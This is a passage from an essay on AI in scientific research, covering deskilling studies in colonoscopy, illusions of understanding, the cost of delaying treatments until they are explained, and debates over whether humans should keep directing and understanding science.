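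A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using the software and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the other seven, who were less experienced, the rate was 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent with the software and 36.3 per cent after its removal. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse afterwards than at the start.

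The trial does not rule out a loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors also had well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some harm.

These studies make it fairly likely that people learn less when AI supplies the answers, but they do not settle whether experts lose what they already know. None of them followed scientists over a career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that the larger question is hard to settle because experiments can measure learning only in small groups, while companies' records cover vast numbers of users but do not show what anyone has learned. The existing evidence is enough to justify training some people without AI, which is much easier than rebuilding a lost skill.

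### Illusions of understanding

People who know that they lack a skill can ask for help. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett worry about scientists who do not know it. They describe three mistaken beliefs that AI could encourage:

- Scientists think they understand something more deeply than they do. A model might predict a phenomenon with 97 per cent accuracy, and its users might take this for an explanation.
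- They think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
- They think an AI tool has no point of view, or represents everyone's, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

All three make correction less likely. People are unlikely to search for errors in something they believe they have already explained, or for hypotheses they do not know they have left out. Messeri and Crockett argue that better models would not solve the problem and might make it worse, because people trust a system more when it is convincing.

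Their evidence comes mostly from psychology experiments on people who are not scientists. For instance, participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said that they understood it better, although nobody had explained it to them. People who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew. Scientists probably make the same mistake, especially outside their own specialty, but these experiments do not show how often.

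In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used AI learned less than those who did not. They also rated their own learning lower, so they were at least partly aware of the gap. An unaided test like the ones Heidari and Mohseni propose would show the gap even to people who had not noticed it.

### The cost of delay

Slower science can lead to more deaths. In the RECOVERY trial, 13.6 per cent of patients given the usual care died, compared with 12.4 per cent of those given baricitinib, a difference of about 1.2 deaths per 100 patients. If that estimate is right, a rule that kept baricitinib from 100,000 such patients until scientists could explain its effect would have led to about 1,200 more deaths.

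Medicine has never followed such a rule. Surgeons used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a full explanation of how they work, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium without one. So the objector can reasonably ask why anyone should accept slower research to understand what already works.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that their framework sets out what science may call understood and does not restrict which treatments people may use. AI may propose a drug, and doctors may use it after a successful trial, while others look for the explanation. They add that using something nobody understands has a drawback, because people are less able to foresee how it might fail. In the extreme case, humanity's survival could depend on being able to repair or replace the systems it relies on.

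The first reply deals with most of the objection about patients, but not with delays in the research itself, such as the time beginners spend on work that AI could do faster. For these cases Heidari and Mohseni propose an urgent-need track, on which researchers could leave even the investigation and its interpretation to AI, though humans would still direct the research throughout. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must decide democratically to use the track, researchers must disclose that they used it, and the results must get priority for later study.

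A democratic decision in the middle of an epidemic could take longer than the research it was supposed to speed up. Governments would therefore have to agree in advance on what counts as exceptional, and Heidari and Mohseni do not say who would do this or how. They also acknowledge that explaining results that already work would take money away from finding new ones, but they think the value of understanding justifies the cost.

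The criterion also has a drawback, since a trial takes time, but the benefit to patients is greater. Without the trial, nobody would know whether the drug saved people or killed them. Lithium also shows how observation can partly make up for a missing explanation. An effective dose is close to a poisonous one, so doctors measure the level in a patient's blood and adjust the treatment.

### Whether understanding is a separate aim

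Heidari and Mohseni argue that understanding is valuable in itself, helps people find and correct failures, and lets a society decide together what to do. They say that if people could one day confirm that AI systems were reliable and shared their aims, the second reason would become somewhat weaker but the other two would not. They are therefore committed to understanding as an aim separate from correction.

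Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment in particle physics and the products of every chemical reaction. They think scientists would use it but would still want to know how it arrived at its answers. If people could also check each answer by measurement, the oracle would fully meet the correctability criterion, but scientists would still want an explanation.

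Krenn and Champion take their account of understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculations. Krenn's own work gives an example. Programs that design quantum-physics experiments had produced solutions that took his team weeks to understand. The team then wrote Theseus, a program that presents its solutions as simplified graphs. The physicists saw at once from one graph why a way of entangling particles worked, and could extend it to more complicated cases.

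De Regt's definition does not require the scientists to be human. If understanding is the aim of science, an AI system might achieve it, and Krenn and Champion hope to build systems that do. To conclude that the understanding must be human, Heidari and Mohseni need the further premise that science serves human ends and people cannot direct what they do not understand. Someone who thinks that science aims at understanding wherever it occurs could consistently reject that premise.

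People can correct a claim about a drug without knowing how the drug works, as with aspirin, but the correction may come late. The maker of the sedative thalidomide withdrew it in Germany in 1961, after doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. Biologists did not identify the protein through which it causes them until 2010. Observation was enough to correct the claim that the drug was safe, but only after thousands of children had been harmed. People might have recognized the danger sooner if they had understood the drug better.

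An editor can accept an AI contribution that nobody can explain, as long as people can still find out if it is wrong. A university has the further task of teaching scientists enough about their field to choose a measurement that could reveal an error and to recognise a strange result. The scientific community must maintain this knowledge over time, but nobody has to explain each result before using it.

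Human direction is harder to justify as a means of correction, because an AI system could choose every topic in a field without making any claim harder to check. In the debate published by Binz and colleagues, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman want people to keep choosing the problems that science works on, however capable AI becomes. Eric Schulz and colleagues answer that if a system had a good record of choosing fruitful topics, they would let it choose, within legal and ethical limits. The case for keeping the choice in human hands has to rest on what people want science to do for them. A good record does little to settle that, because someone has to decide which topics count as fruitful.
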